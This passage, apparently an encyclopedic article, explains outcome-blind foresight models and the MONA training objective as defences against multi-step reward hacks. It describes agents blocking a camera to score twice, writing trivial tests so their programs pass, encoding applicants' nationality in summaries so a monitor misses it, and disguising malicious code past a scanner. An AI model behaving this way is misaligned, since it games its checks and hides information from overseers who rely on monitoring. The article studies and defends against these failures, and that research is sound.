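# Training foresight models on an overseer's predictions instead of realized outcomes

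## Agents, overseers and rewards for future value

A foresight model scores an AI agent's action by how useful it is likely to be later. Developers can use that score as a reward in training, so the agent is rewarded for a helpful early step immediately instead of at the end of the task. Many foresight models learn from records of what followed earlier actions. An outcome-blind foresight model is trained without those records and reproduces what an overseer expects an action to achieve. The overseer is the person, group or trusted AI system whose judgment supplies the reward. This approach comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that an agent trained on results will produce good-looking results in ways that nobody foresaw or would want.

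Rewards for future usefulness matter most in long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents built from language models, defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions needed to finish it. It reports that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as the horizon grows. Training has to spread that reward back over dozens of actions, and spreading it evenly credits steps that had nothing to do with the success. A common remedy is to reward individual steps, which requires estimating each step's value before the task is over. A foresight model is one way to make that estimate.

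### How later rewards reach earlier actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action and gets a number (the reward). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could react to. A step can be as small as one move in a board game or as large as a page of code. One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on.

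Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. In state $s_t$ the agent should then choose

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,\big[\,r(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\,V(s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the action itself, $V$ is the value of the state it leads to, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen next. (Many systems also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, which the formula leaves out.) The second term holds every later reward, so an action that earns nothing can still be the best one available.

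Algorithms get at $V$ in different ways. Value iteration, which suits small puzzles, fills in a table of values from the end backwards:

$$V_t(s)\leftarrow\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,r_t(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s')\,\big]$$

After the first pass, only states one move away from a payoff have a positive value. The next pass extends this to states two moves away, and after enough passes the starting position has a positive value too. Developers of language-model agents more often use policy-gradient methods, which play out whole episodes and then make each action more or less likely according to the rewards that came after it. Both approaches credit early steps for later rewards without any check on why those rewards were high.

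### Reward hacks, and a puzzle that contains one

A reward hack, or exploit, is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues sort hacks by how many steps they need. In a single-step reward hack, a single undesired action earns a high reward. For example, a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion because raters like agreement, or a coding agent writes a program that recognises the expected test cases and returns the expected answers. In a multi-step reward hack, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed and none is enough alone. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because early actions can undermine the checks on later ones and a long enough sequence can lead to situations that no human has met before.

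Camera Dropbox, a puzzle that Farquhar and colleagues based on a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong, is a very simple example of a multi-step hack. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that holds two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera past the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole without ending the episode, and then push in the blocking box too.

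The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 on every step, with a limit of 50 steps. The length of each route depends on the starting position. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 25, the intended route returns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the exploit returns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Farquhar and colleagues also wrote down the reward they intended, which the agent never receives. It gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. Under this reward, the exploit returns 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25.

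Neither half of the exploit increases the reward on its own, because blocking the camera doesn't put a box in the hole, and without the blocking, the episode ends before a second box can go in. Value iteration still finds the combination, and 25 passes are enough to carry the 1.75 back to the starting position.

### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The myopic part deletes $V$ from the formula, so that training optimizes each action only for its own reward. In Camera Dropbox, this alone produces a useless agent, because except at the hole, every move earns −0.01, whether it is towards a box or away from it. When Farquhar and colleagues removed all other guidance, the agent could solve the puzzle only by optimizing over a longer stretch of future steps.

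Approval supplies the guidance. The full objective is

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,\big[\,r^{I}(s_t,a)+r^{A}(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Approval sits where $V$ used to be. The agent still gets credit for planning ahead, but only for as much of the plan as the overseer can see the point of.

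Suppose the first step of an episode leaves nine more steps to finish the job properly if it follows the intended route, and eleven if it goes towards the blocking position. An overseer who has only the intended solution in mind would put the remaining value at 0.91 and 0.89 respectively.

| First move | Immediate reward | Later rewards on that route | Return | Approval | Immediate reward plus approval |
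|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the intended push | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning takes the route with the higher return and blocks the camera. An agent trained with MONA chooses its move by the figures in the last column, so it moves towards the intended push. The overseer rated the other move lower only because it is a detour.

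Developers can implement this with small changes to existing algorithms. With value iteration, the developer adds approval to the reward and stops after one pass. With a policy-gradient method, the developer splits each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update on those steps as separate episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in Camera Dropbox. To generate approval, they solved the puzzle under the reward they intended and used the values of that solution, which amounts to an overseer with perfect foresight about the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released for neural-network agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the exploit 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With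 MONA the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This is a very clear result about the objective, but people who need an agent to solve a hard problem won't have the values of the correct solution to use as approval.

### What the foresight model supplies

The neural-network agents in Camera Dropbox trained for about a million steps. No person could judge that many actions, so the foresight model stands in for the overseer. It scores a proposed action in a given state, and the score serves as $r^{A}$. A developer can train the model on a sample of the overseer's judgments, or prompt a language model to estimate how useful the overseer would expect the action to be. Farquhar and colleagues also allow for hand-written rules and for much slower sources, such as prediction markets or whole research projects, because a score can take longer to produce during training than it could once the agent is in use.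 The agent may explain its action before it is scored, although this makes single-step hacks more likely. One score often covers both $r^{I}$ and $r^{A}$, as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with language models.

What makes a foresight model outcome-blind is the target it learns to match. Call the overseer prediction $p$: the overseer's estimate, made before the result is known, of what the action will achieve. Call the return that the agent went on to collect $G$. It is one kind of realized outcome, a term that covers whatever happened after the action, including any reward measured later. A simple way to train a foresight model $f$ is to minimize its squared error, and the choice is between

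$$\big(f(s,a)-p\big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(f(s,a)-G\big)^2.$$

A model fitted to $G$ is a learned value function, a standard component of reinforcement learning. Its target for the first move towards blocking the camera would be 1.76 if the recorded episode went on to complete the exploit. The outcome-blind model's target for the same move would be 0.89. Either model can supply the same term in the MONA objective, but a myopic agent rewarded with accurate estimates of $G$ would go back to blocking the camera. This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should not depend on observed consequences.

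Full blindness requires that no label, input or selection step used to build the model depend on realized outcomes, so it covers more than the training target. For example, a prompted model has no training target of this kind, but it isn't fully blind if a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one whose scores best match the outcomes.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano described the core of the idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. The quality of Arthur's actions is limited by whichever of the two is weaker. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks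 are good, and Hugh may be wrong. Christiano proposed strengthening Hugh with time, computers and assistants, and letting him judge very small decisions in depth.

Christiano also noticed that an overseer who knows too much can give bad guidance. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the choice that is in fact best 1 and every other choice 0, Arthur drives across, because driving is 99% likely to be the best choice. Hugh should instead reward the choice that is best before the facts are known, or give a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses, and Christiano thought he should probably do both. The 2014 proposal still allows Hugh to use outcomes, since it lists the benefit of hindsight among the resources he might use in making his ratings.

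In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguished foresight from hindsight more sharply. One of their examples is an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns and comes to prefer actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit, preferred the process-based design for two reasons. Outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect for forecasts or policies that play out over decades, and an AI system that learns from outcome measures will eventually have an incentive to game them. Stuhlmüller and Byun credit most of the essay's new ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

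Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took up the proposal and explained his version to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in a long exchange of comments. Byrnes (2023) described the procedure in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. The AI thinks in a sealed environment, with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, and then proposes a step. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseers pause execution and judge how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out. Training on their judgment updates the model only on what it did since the previous step, so no training signal spans a period in which its actions had real consequences. Karnofsky's version allows the AI to think for hours in ways no human can follow, whereas Ought's aimed to limit opaque computation. Byrnes accepted that the procedure removes one source of dangerous training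 signals, but doubted that such an agent could get anything significant done.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this line of thought into the objective above and tested it on Camera Dropbox and two language-model tasks. They describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar conceptual aim. Byrnes has since added "MONA" to the title of his essay.

The older name, process supervision, is easily confused with a term used in work on mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) uses it to mean rewarding each correct step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. OpenAI trained one reward model on judgments of individual steps and another on final results, then had each pick the best of many finished solutions to a problem. The step-trained model picked correct solutions more often, and its lead widened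 as the number of candidates grew. But process supervision in this sense doesn't prevent an early step from being rewarded for a high score later on, because ordinary reinforcement learning still adds up the step scores over the episode. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained this way has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and also achieves a high outcome reward. In their main experiments, MONA agents and ordinary agents received identical step rewards, and only the ordinary agents learned multi-step hacks.

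The step scores themselves can also carry outcome information. Human judgments are expensive. The best-known mathematical dataset needed 800,000 of them, and Chen and colleagues say no developer of agents could afford that for each new task. Much of the later research therefore looks for step scores that need no human labels, and some methods calculate them from how the attempt turned out. Farquhar and colleagues rule out these outcome-based methods as sources of approval.

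## Why hiding outcomes blocks one route for reward hacks

When developers calculate a step's score from how the attempt turned out, the payoff of an exploit flows back to the steps that prepared it. A prediction that the overseer made beforehand contains that payoff only if the overseer saw the exploit coming. The case for outcome-blind foresight models rests on this difference, and it has four premises:

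1. An exploit raises the measured return.
2. A foresight model fitted to returns credits the set-up action with that payoff.
3. An agent that receives the model's scores as its reward learns to take the set-up action.
4. A prediction made beforehand can't reflect a payoff that the overseer doesn't foresee.

If the foresight model reproduces the overseer's predictions, an action that sets up an exploit the overseer did not foresee earns no extra approval, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer that action. This defence does not require the overseer to ever recognise the exploit. Developers mostly rely instead on what Farquhar and colleagues call patching, which means noticing bad behaviour and then changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Patching does not work on exploits that nobody notices.

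### The argument in Camera Dropbox

In Camera Dropbox, a model fitted to returns needs surprisingly few exploits in its data before its scores start to favour them. Suppose that an episode that opens with a move towards the blocking position can end in two ways. Either the agent completes the exploit and collects 1.76 after the opening move, or it gives up the detour, does the job properly and collects 0.89. If a share $q$ of these episodes end in the exploit, the model with the smallest squared error gives the opening move the average of the two:

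$$f = 1.76\,q + 0.89\,(1-q)$$

The opening move of the intended route scores 0.91. Once $q$ is above about 2.3%, the formula gives a higher score for starting towards the camera, so the agent earns more by starting that way. The later moves of the exploit gain credit in the same way, so the agent completes it more often, which raises $q$ and moves the opening move's score towards 1.76. The outcome-blind model's score for starting towards the camera stays at 0.89 whatever $q$ is, because its training doesn't depend on $q$.

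An exploit raises the return by definition, and if the agent sometimes stumbles on it, the fitted model and the agent need only ordinary competence to learn its value and pursue it. But developers have to work to maintain the premise that the overseer's predictions exclude the exploit's payoff. An overseer who looks through finished episodes might notice that agents heading for the camera tend to score well, and start to rate that move highly without knowing why. The predictions would then include the payoff even though nobody had foreseen the exploit.

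Farquhar and colleagues give a more realistic example of an exploit that earns no extra approval. They imagine an agent that is asked to make money by operating a computer and discovers that it can do so by emailing malicious software. Its developers scan all outgoing code. If they train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to disguise the code, because disguised code gets past the scanner and makes money. Under MONA, disguising the code earns no extra reward, because the disguised version looks no more useful to the overseer than the plain one, even if the overseer has never thought about disguises.

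### Why the agent must also be short-sighted

Hiding outcomes from the foresight model doesn't stop an agent from planning around the model's scores. The scores are rewards, and an agent optimized over many steps will try to maximize their sum. Suppose a coding agent can rearrange its records so that its next ten steps look slightly better to the overseer than they are. If rearranging them lowers its approval by 0.1 now but raises it by 0.05 at each later step, the agent's total approval rises by 0.4. The agent has then acted to win undeserved approval later, even though the overseer never saw an outcome. Heath makes the same point about MONA, that an agent planning over many steps can game approval on its own.

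Blindness and short-sighted optimization are therefore separate conditions, and each closes a different route:

| Source of approval | Agent optimized one step at a time | Agent optimized over the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predictions | An unforeseen later payoff doesn't reach the set-up action | Later rewards, including undeserved approval, reach the set-up action |
| Realized outcomes | The payoff reaches the set-up action through its approval | The payoff reaches the set-up action by both routes |

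Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent planned in Camera Dropbox by changing the number of passes of value iteration. The approval still came from the intended solution, but the exploit became more common as the agent looked further ahead. In another version of the puzzle, blocking the camera took one, two or three semi-transparent boxes. The more boxes the exploit needed, the further ahead the agent could look before it began using it. Developers of a real system won't know the length of the shortest exploit, so they would have to use a low estimate.

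Language models can also go wrong when training adds up step scores that come from human judgment. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions, then trained language models to maximize the sum of its scores. Steps that planned an approach scored well, while attempts at the solution often contained mistakes and scored badly. The language models learned to think about the problem without solving it, and training collapsed almost at once. Valuing each step by the lowest of the scores still to come, instead of their sum, greatly reduced the problem.

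This shows that basing the scores on human judgment is not enough protection. It is weaker evidence for optimizing one step at a time, which Cheng and colleagues didn't try. The planning steps scored well on their own, so an agent trained that way might also have come to favour them.

### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues also formalize the argument with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each action, state and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The nodes for the rewards that training maximizes are called utility nodes.

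The theorem depends on a definition of what it means for an agent to have a reason to steer some variable $X$. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, suppose that the agent could choose how its decision affects $X$ separately from how it affects everything else. If that choice would matter to the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. Formally, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ has to satisfy

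$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d}\mid o\,\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U\mid o\,\big]$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its total utility. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ behaved as though the agent had made the decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision it really made. Everitt and colleagues proved that there is a simple way to check a diagram for such incentives. A control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node.

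Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies this test to an agent taking the action $a_i$, which leads to the state $s_i$. That state determines the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the approval $r^A_i$. According to the theorem, a MONA agent has control incentives on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives on every state and reward from $s_i$ to the end of the episode.

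The proof traces the paths from an action to utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node. Arrows lead from the action to $s_i$, and from there through each later state to its reward. All these states and rewards lie on paths to utility, so the agent can have an incentive to control them. In MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ are utility nodes for the action $a_i$. Paths lead to them through $s_i$, but no arrow leads to them from a later state or reward, so no path to utility can pass through one.

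The diagram shows why the method needs both conditions. Short-sighted optimization removes the later rewards from the utility nodes, and blindness prevents any arrow from a later state to the approval. If a developer calculated the approval from what happened two steps later, a path would lead from the action, through that later state, to the approval. The agent could then have an incentive to control the later state, even if it optimized over only a single step.

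The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't establish how an agent will behave. Everitt and colleagues point out that control incentives exclude side effects, so every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way even if the agent has no incentive to change it. The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to control $r^A_i$ itself, for example by persuading a human rater that the action will turn out well.

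### Two experiments with identical feedback

Farquhar and colleagues compared short-sighted optimization with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Each episode had two steps, the minimum for a multi-step hack. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the reward for the second.

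In the test-driven development task, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A fixed language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

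After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, its only test was a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. It earned a high return, but its programs did badly on reliable tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned a lower return and did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained each method ten times.

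MONA didn't reward the agent for writing varied tests, so ten copies of one correct test would have received full marks for correctness and validity. But the agent also got no reward on the first step for making the tests easier for the program to pass, so it had no incentive to reduce whatever variety the language model produced by default. A model with worse defaults might have written worse tests under the same rewards.

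In the loan task, the agent summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The designers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a second language model read each summary and deducted up to 1 for references to nationality. The decision earned 1 if it matched the label in the dataset and −1 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the labels so that nationality predicted all of them and the applicant's cash flow predicted 70%. An agent that went by cash flow and ignored nationality could therefore average

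$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4.$$

The MONA agent reached about this score. The ordinary agent scored well above it, even though the monitor deducted almost nothing from either agent. The ordinary agent's summaries had come to encode nationality in a way the monitor missed. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications and kept the original labels. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The researchers ran the training five times with each method.

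The monitor mattered very little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it openly and still passed the information on in a hidden form. Farquhar and colleagues think the language model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

They also checked whether the loan exploit needed two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to a language model that received no further training and compared that model's decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the agent had only a small advantage over this model, so its summaries were already influencing a model that had never been trained to interpret them. The agent's advantage grew later, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other. The exploit therefore began as close to a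 single-step hack and became a multi-step one.

There is good evidence that MONA doesn't succeed just by keeping the agent from discovering exploits. In the test-driven development experiment, both the MONA agent and the ordinary agent tried multi-step hacks, but only the ordinary agent adopted them. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always used the exploit. The agent unlearned it and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

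These results are strong evidence that short-sighted optimization can prevent a multi-step hack, but they don't show whether hiding outcomes from graders helps, because the graders of the first step couldn't see outcomes under either method. To test that, researchers have to keep the optimization the same and change where the approval comes from.

### When approval came from a frozen model's results

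Farquhar and colleagues did this in another version of the loan experiment. The agent still optimized one step at a time, but a frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision then served as the approval for the summary, replacing a language model's judgment. Playing an episode forward like this is called a rollout.

In this setup, the agent can't use its summary to coordinate with its own later decisions, but it can still influence the frozen model, and it quickly learned to do so. Its summaries again carried information about nationality, and changing the nationality in the applications again changed the results. The exploit came back, even though the frozen model received no training or reward, because the approval for the summary now included the reward from the exploit.

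This is the most direct evidence that hiding outcomes matters, but it comes from a single two-step task. The exploit was also easy to find, because the ordinary agent's early summaries had influenced a frozen model too. The comparison changed more than access to outcomes. In the main experiment, approval for a summary depended on whether it referred to nationality, whereas the rollout measured whether the summary led to a rewarded decision. A cleaner experiment would compare agents trained on an overseer's prediction of the decision's reward with agents trained on the reward itself.

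Heath's pilot study in Camera Dropbox seems at first to be a counterexample, because the best run never used the exploit even though approval came from classifiers that learned from outcomes. Heath trained two classifiers on recorded episodes, one to estimate the probability of the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability of the exploit. Approval was the difference between the two estimates.

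However, that agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The labels also identified which episodes contained the exploit. Developers don't have such labels for undiscovered exploits, so the pilot provides little evidence about the case the argument is meant to cover.

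### Single-step hacks and accidents

A single-step hack gets its reward immediately, so hiding later outcomes from the foresight model doesn't prevent it. In test-driven development, for example, the agent could still tailor its program to the test cases. Farquhar and colleagues rely on other methods to deal with such hacks.

Whether a hack counts as single-step also depends on how developers divide a task into steps. If they treated writing the tests and writing the program as one step, MONA would reward trivial tests just as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They add that the safe size might be very small for a highly capable agent, and that nobody knows how small.

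An agent can also reach an exploit by accident, if the set-up action happens to look useful for some other reason. For example, the overseer in Camera Dropbox might approve of moving a box out of the way, and the box might end up in front of the camera, which completes the set-up. If the agent is later behind the second box with the hole just ahead, one push earns an immediate reward of 1. A short-sighted agent will make that push unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the reward.

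Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. They consider accidental exploits much less dangerous than those that training actively searches for, and think a short-sighted agent is very unlikely to stumble on a long, multi-step exploit in the real world. This is plausible for exploits that need many unusual actions in a row, but less reassuring when the set-up consists of ordinary, useful-looking work, because the overseer would approve of each step anyway.

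The agent may also have goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a lasting character, the model might pursue a multi-step hack that its training never rewarded. Hiding outcomes removes one reason for an agent to learn such a plan, but not motives it acquired elsewhere.

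## What counts as access to an outcome

Every competent overseer knows something about outcomes. A programmer who approves of testing code early has probably seen what happens without it, and an overseer with no such experience couldn't judge a plan at all. The rule against access to realized outcomes must therefore cover only some outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues clearly forbid approval based on the observed consequences of the action being judged, but their rule doesn't settle what the overseer is allowed to have learned from other episodes.

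A thought experiment gives a more exact rule. Keep the situation $s$ and the action $a$ the same, and imagine that everything the agent's actions led to during training had turned out differently. If $Y$ stands for all those results, the foresight model is outcome-blind when

$$f_{Y=y}(s,a)=f_{Y=y'}(s,a)$$

for any two sets of results $y$ and $y'$. Results of earlier steps may still appear in $s$. When the agent has just pushed a box, the box's new position is part of the situation in which the overseer judges the next push. A model fitted to the returns of last week's episodes fails the test, even though it scores today's action before anyone knows how today's episode will end. The programmer's general experience passes, because it didn't come from the agent's training.

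Few practical systems will pass in every respect, and Ought (2022) expected most to end up somewhere between process-based and outcome-based. But a leak of outcome information isn't always dangerous. The four-premise argument needs only its last premise to hold, which is that a prediction can't contain the payoff of an exploit the overseer doesn't foresee. Some outcome information doesn't carry that payoff, so leaking it doesn't violate the premise.

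### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They generally expect that making approval depend more on outcomes will increase observed rewards but reduce safety, because training can then find strategies that people struggle to understand.

In the most restrictive method, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves of an action if it would help with that plan. This method doesn't use the action's outcome, but it gives the agent no credit for a plan the overseer couldn't carry out. In a looser method, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing one. They also put the approval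 from their main experiments in this category. The overseer can instead delegate the prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. This still doesn't use the action's outcome, but the predictor may foresee things the overseer doesn't.

The other three methods continue the episode to see what happens. In the first, the overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator or the real environment and bases approval on the reward this earns, so the outcome information comes from the overseer's choices. This blocks exploits that the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but the overseer may complete others without noticing, and the agent has an incentive to steer the overseer into doing so. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker produced this kind of failure. In the second method, the agent finishes the task in the simulator. A perfect simulator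 gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, while an imperfect one doesn't reveal exploits that depend on what it leaves out. In the third, which gives the most access to outcomes, the overseer watches the agent finish in the real environment and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first move towards blocking the camera in Camera Dropbox illustrates the differences. Suppose the agent always completes the exploit after making that move, and the overseer has never thought of the exploit. The first move of the intended route scores 0.91, so giving the first move towards blocking the camera any higher score teaches the agent to block it.

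| Source of approval | Approval for the move towards the camera | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own plan | 0.89 | Camera Dropbox, in an idealized form |
| Overseer's prediction of the action's value | 0.89 | Test-driven development and loan tasks |
| Stronger predictor, asked about measured reward | 1.76 | None by Farquhar and colleagues or Heath |
| Overseer finishes the task | 0.89, or more if the overseer completes the exploit by accident | Loan task, with a frozen model in the overseer's place |
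| Agent finishes in a simulator | 1.76 if the simulated camera can be blocked, otherwise below 0.89 | None by Farquhar and colleagues or Heath |
| Agent finishes in the real environment | 1.76 | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox is hard to place on this scale, since it is based on exact knowledge of consequences. It is safe because those consequences come from a solution that never uses the exploit, and nothing in the agent's own episodes can change them.

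Heath ranks classifiers trained on recorded episodes as safer than the two simulator methods. But the classifiers fail the test for blindness, because their scores would have been different if those episodes had ended differently. Heath left the simulator methods for future work, and most of the proposed safety ranking is still conjecture.

### Prediction markets and the question they answer

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to what happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues announced MONA in a January 2025 blog post. They included prediction markets among the permitted sources of approval and ruled out step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

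A reader objected that traders might correctly guess that the agent's steps would lead to what the contract defined as a "good outcome" without understanding how. The reply conceded that with a market it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the strategy. Three months later, the team went further and wrote that the overseer can't use a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, to find out what will happen and then rate whether they like it.

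These positions may be compatible, because an overseer can ask a market more than one question. Suppose the agent in the loan task can write an honest summary, which leads to decisions based on cash flow and earns 0.4 on average, or a summary that secretly encodes nationality and earns 1. If the overseer asks "How high will the measured reward be?", traders who notice the code will value the coded summary at 1. Approval then favours the coded summary by 0.6, and the overseer may never find out why. Farquhar and colleagues describe this failure as an example of the problem of getting a predictor to act in the overseer's interests.

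If the overseer asks "How far does this serve what I want?", traders who notice the code have a reason to rate the summary lower, because the overseer wants decisions that ignore nationality. The question's wording makes no difference to traders who miss the code.

| | "How high will the measured reward be?" | "How far does this serve what I want?" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor misses the code | No extra approval for the coded summary | No extra approval for the coded summary |
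| Predictor notices the code | Approval 0.6 higher for the coded summary | Approval lower for the coded summary |

Premise 4 covers only exploits that nobody involved in the prediction foresees. A market brings in people who may foresee more than the overseer, so the safeguard then has to come from the question they are asked. The same applies to a single overseer, who would have to give the first move 1.76 if they thought of the camera exploit and answered honestly about measured reward.

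The better question is harder to use in a market because somebody has to decide what the contracts pay. A contract on measured reward can pay out from the records, but this also moves money to traders who spot exploits, so over many episodes the market becomes a predictor trained on outcomes. If the overseer sets the payout after seeing the results, traders will forecast how much the overseer will like them. The question "How much will I like the result?" rewards any exploit whose results look good, even though it sounds close to "How far does this serve what I want?" The team ruled out this arrangement in their later statement.

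A market could instead pay according to the verdict of a panel that studies the proposed action at length but never sees the outcome. Premise 4 would then hold for exploits that the panel doesn't foresee, although traders would gain nothing from foreseeing more than the panel could. All of this is inferred from the loan example. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested a market or compared the wordings.

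### Seeing the immediate result

For agents that operate a computer, Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, recommended showing the overseer the immediate consequence of each action before asking for approval, because this seems safe and should prevent a lot of silly mistakes. In the discussion under the January post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader worried that the agent would learn actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. Shah expected that even without this step, the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. For example, if the agent were booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu", but would then see the menu and approve of going back and clicking on "Book".

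This breaks the strict rule, since the page that loads is a realized outcome of the click. But Theorem 3.1 allows it, because the approval in its diagram depends on the state that the action produces. (This state is $s_{i+1}$ in Shah's notation and $s_i$ in the theorem.) The reward from a multi-step exploit comes later, so the overseer doesn't see it. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who sees the board after the blocking push learns that a box is in front of the camera, but not that the agent will collect a second reward. The four-premise argument therefore still holds for multi-step hacks. Single-step hacks become easier, because the agent can earn approval by making the next screen look good. For example, a coding agent could print a message that all its tests have passed.

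How much the next state reveals about outcomes depends on the length of a step. If a step starts with sending an email and ends when the reply arrives, the next state may include a week of consequences. Shah also suggested that if each action is as small as a click, the agent should take perhaps 100 of them per step, and the overseer would then see the combined result. An agent could both set up an exploit and benefit from it within a step of that size. Showing the overseer the next state is safe only if each step is shorter than the shortest dangerous exploit.

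Byrnes describes a stricter procedure, in which the boss judges an email without sending it. The experiments with language models don't help decide between the two procedures, because in both tasks the grader of the first step read what the agent had written, and the environment produced no separate reaction to show or hide.

### Early predictions trained on later ones

An overseer's opinion of a plan usually improves as the episode unfolds, so developers might want to train the model's early scores on the overseer's later predictions. The foresight model would then minimize

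$$\big(f(s_t,a_t)-p_{t+k}\big)^2$$

where $p_{t+k}$ is the overseer's prediction $k$ steps after the action. This resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that moves an estimate towards a later estimate. Every target is still a prediction and the final result appears nowhere in the formula. But the overseer has now watched $k$ steps of consequences.

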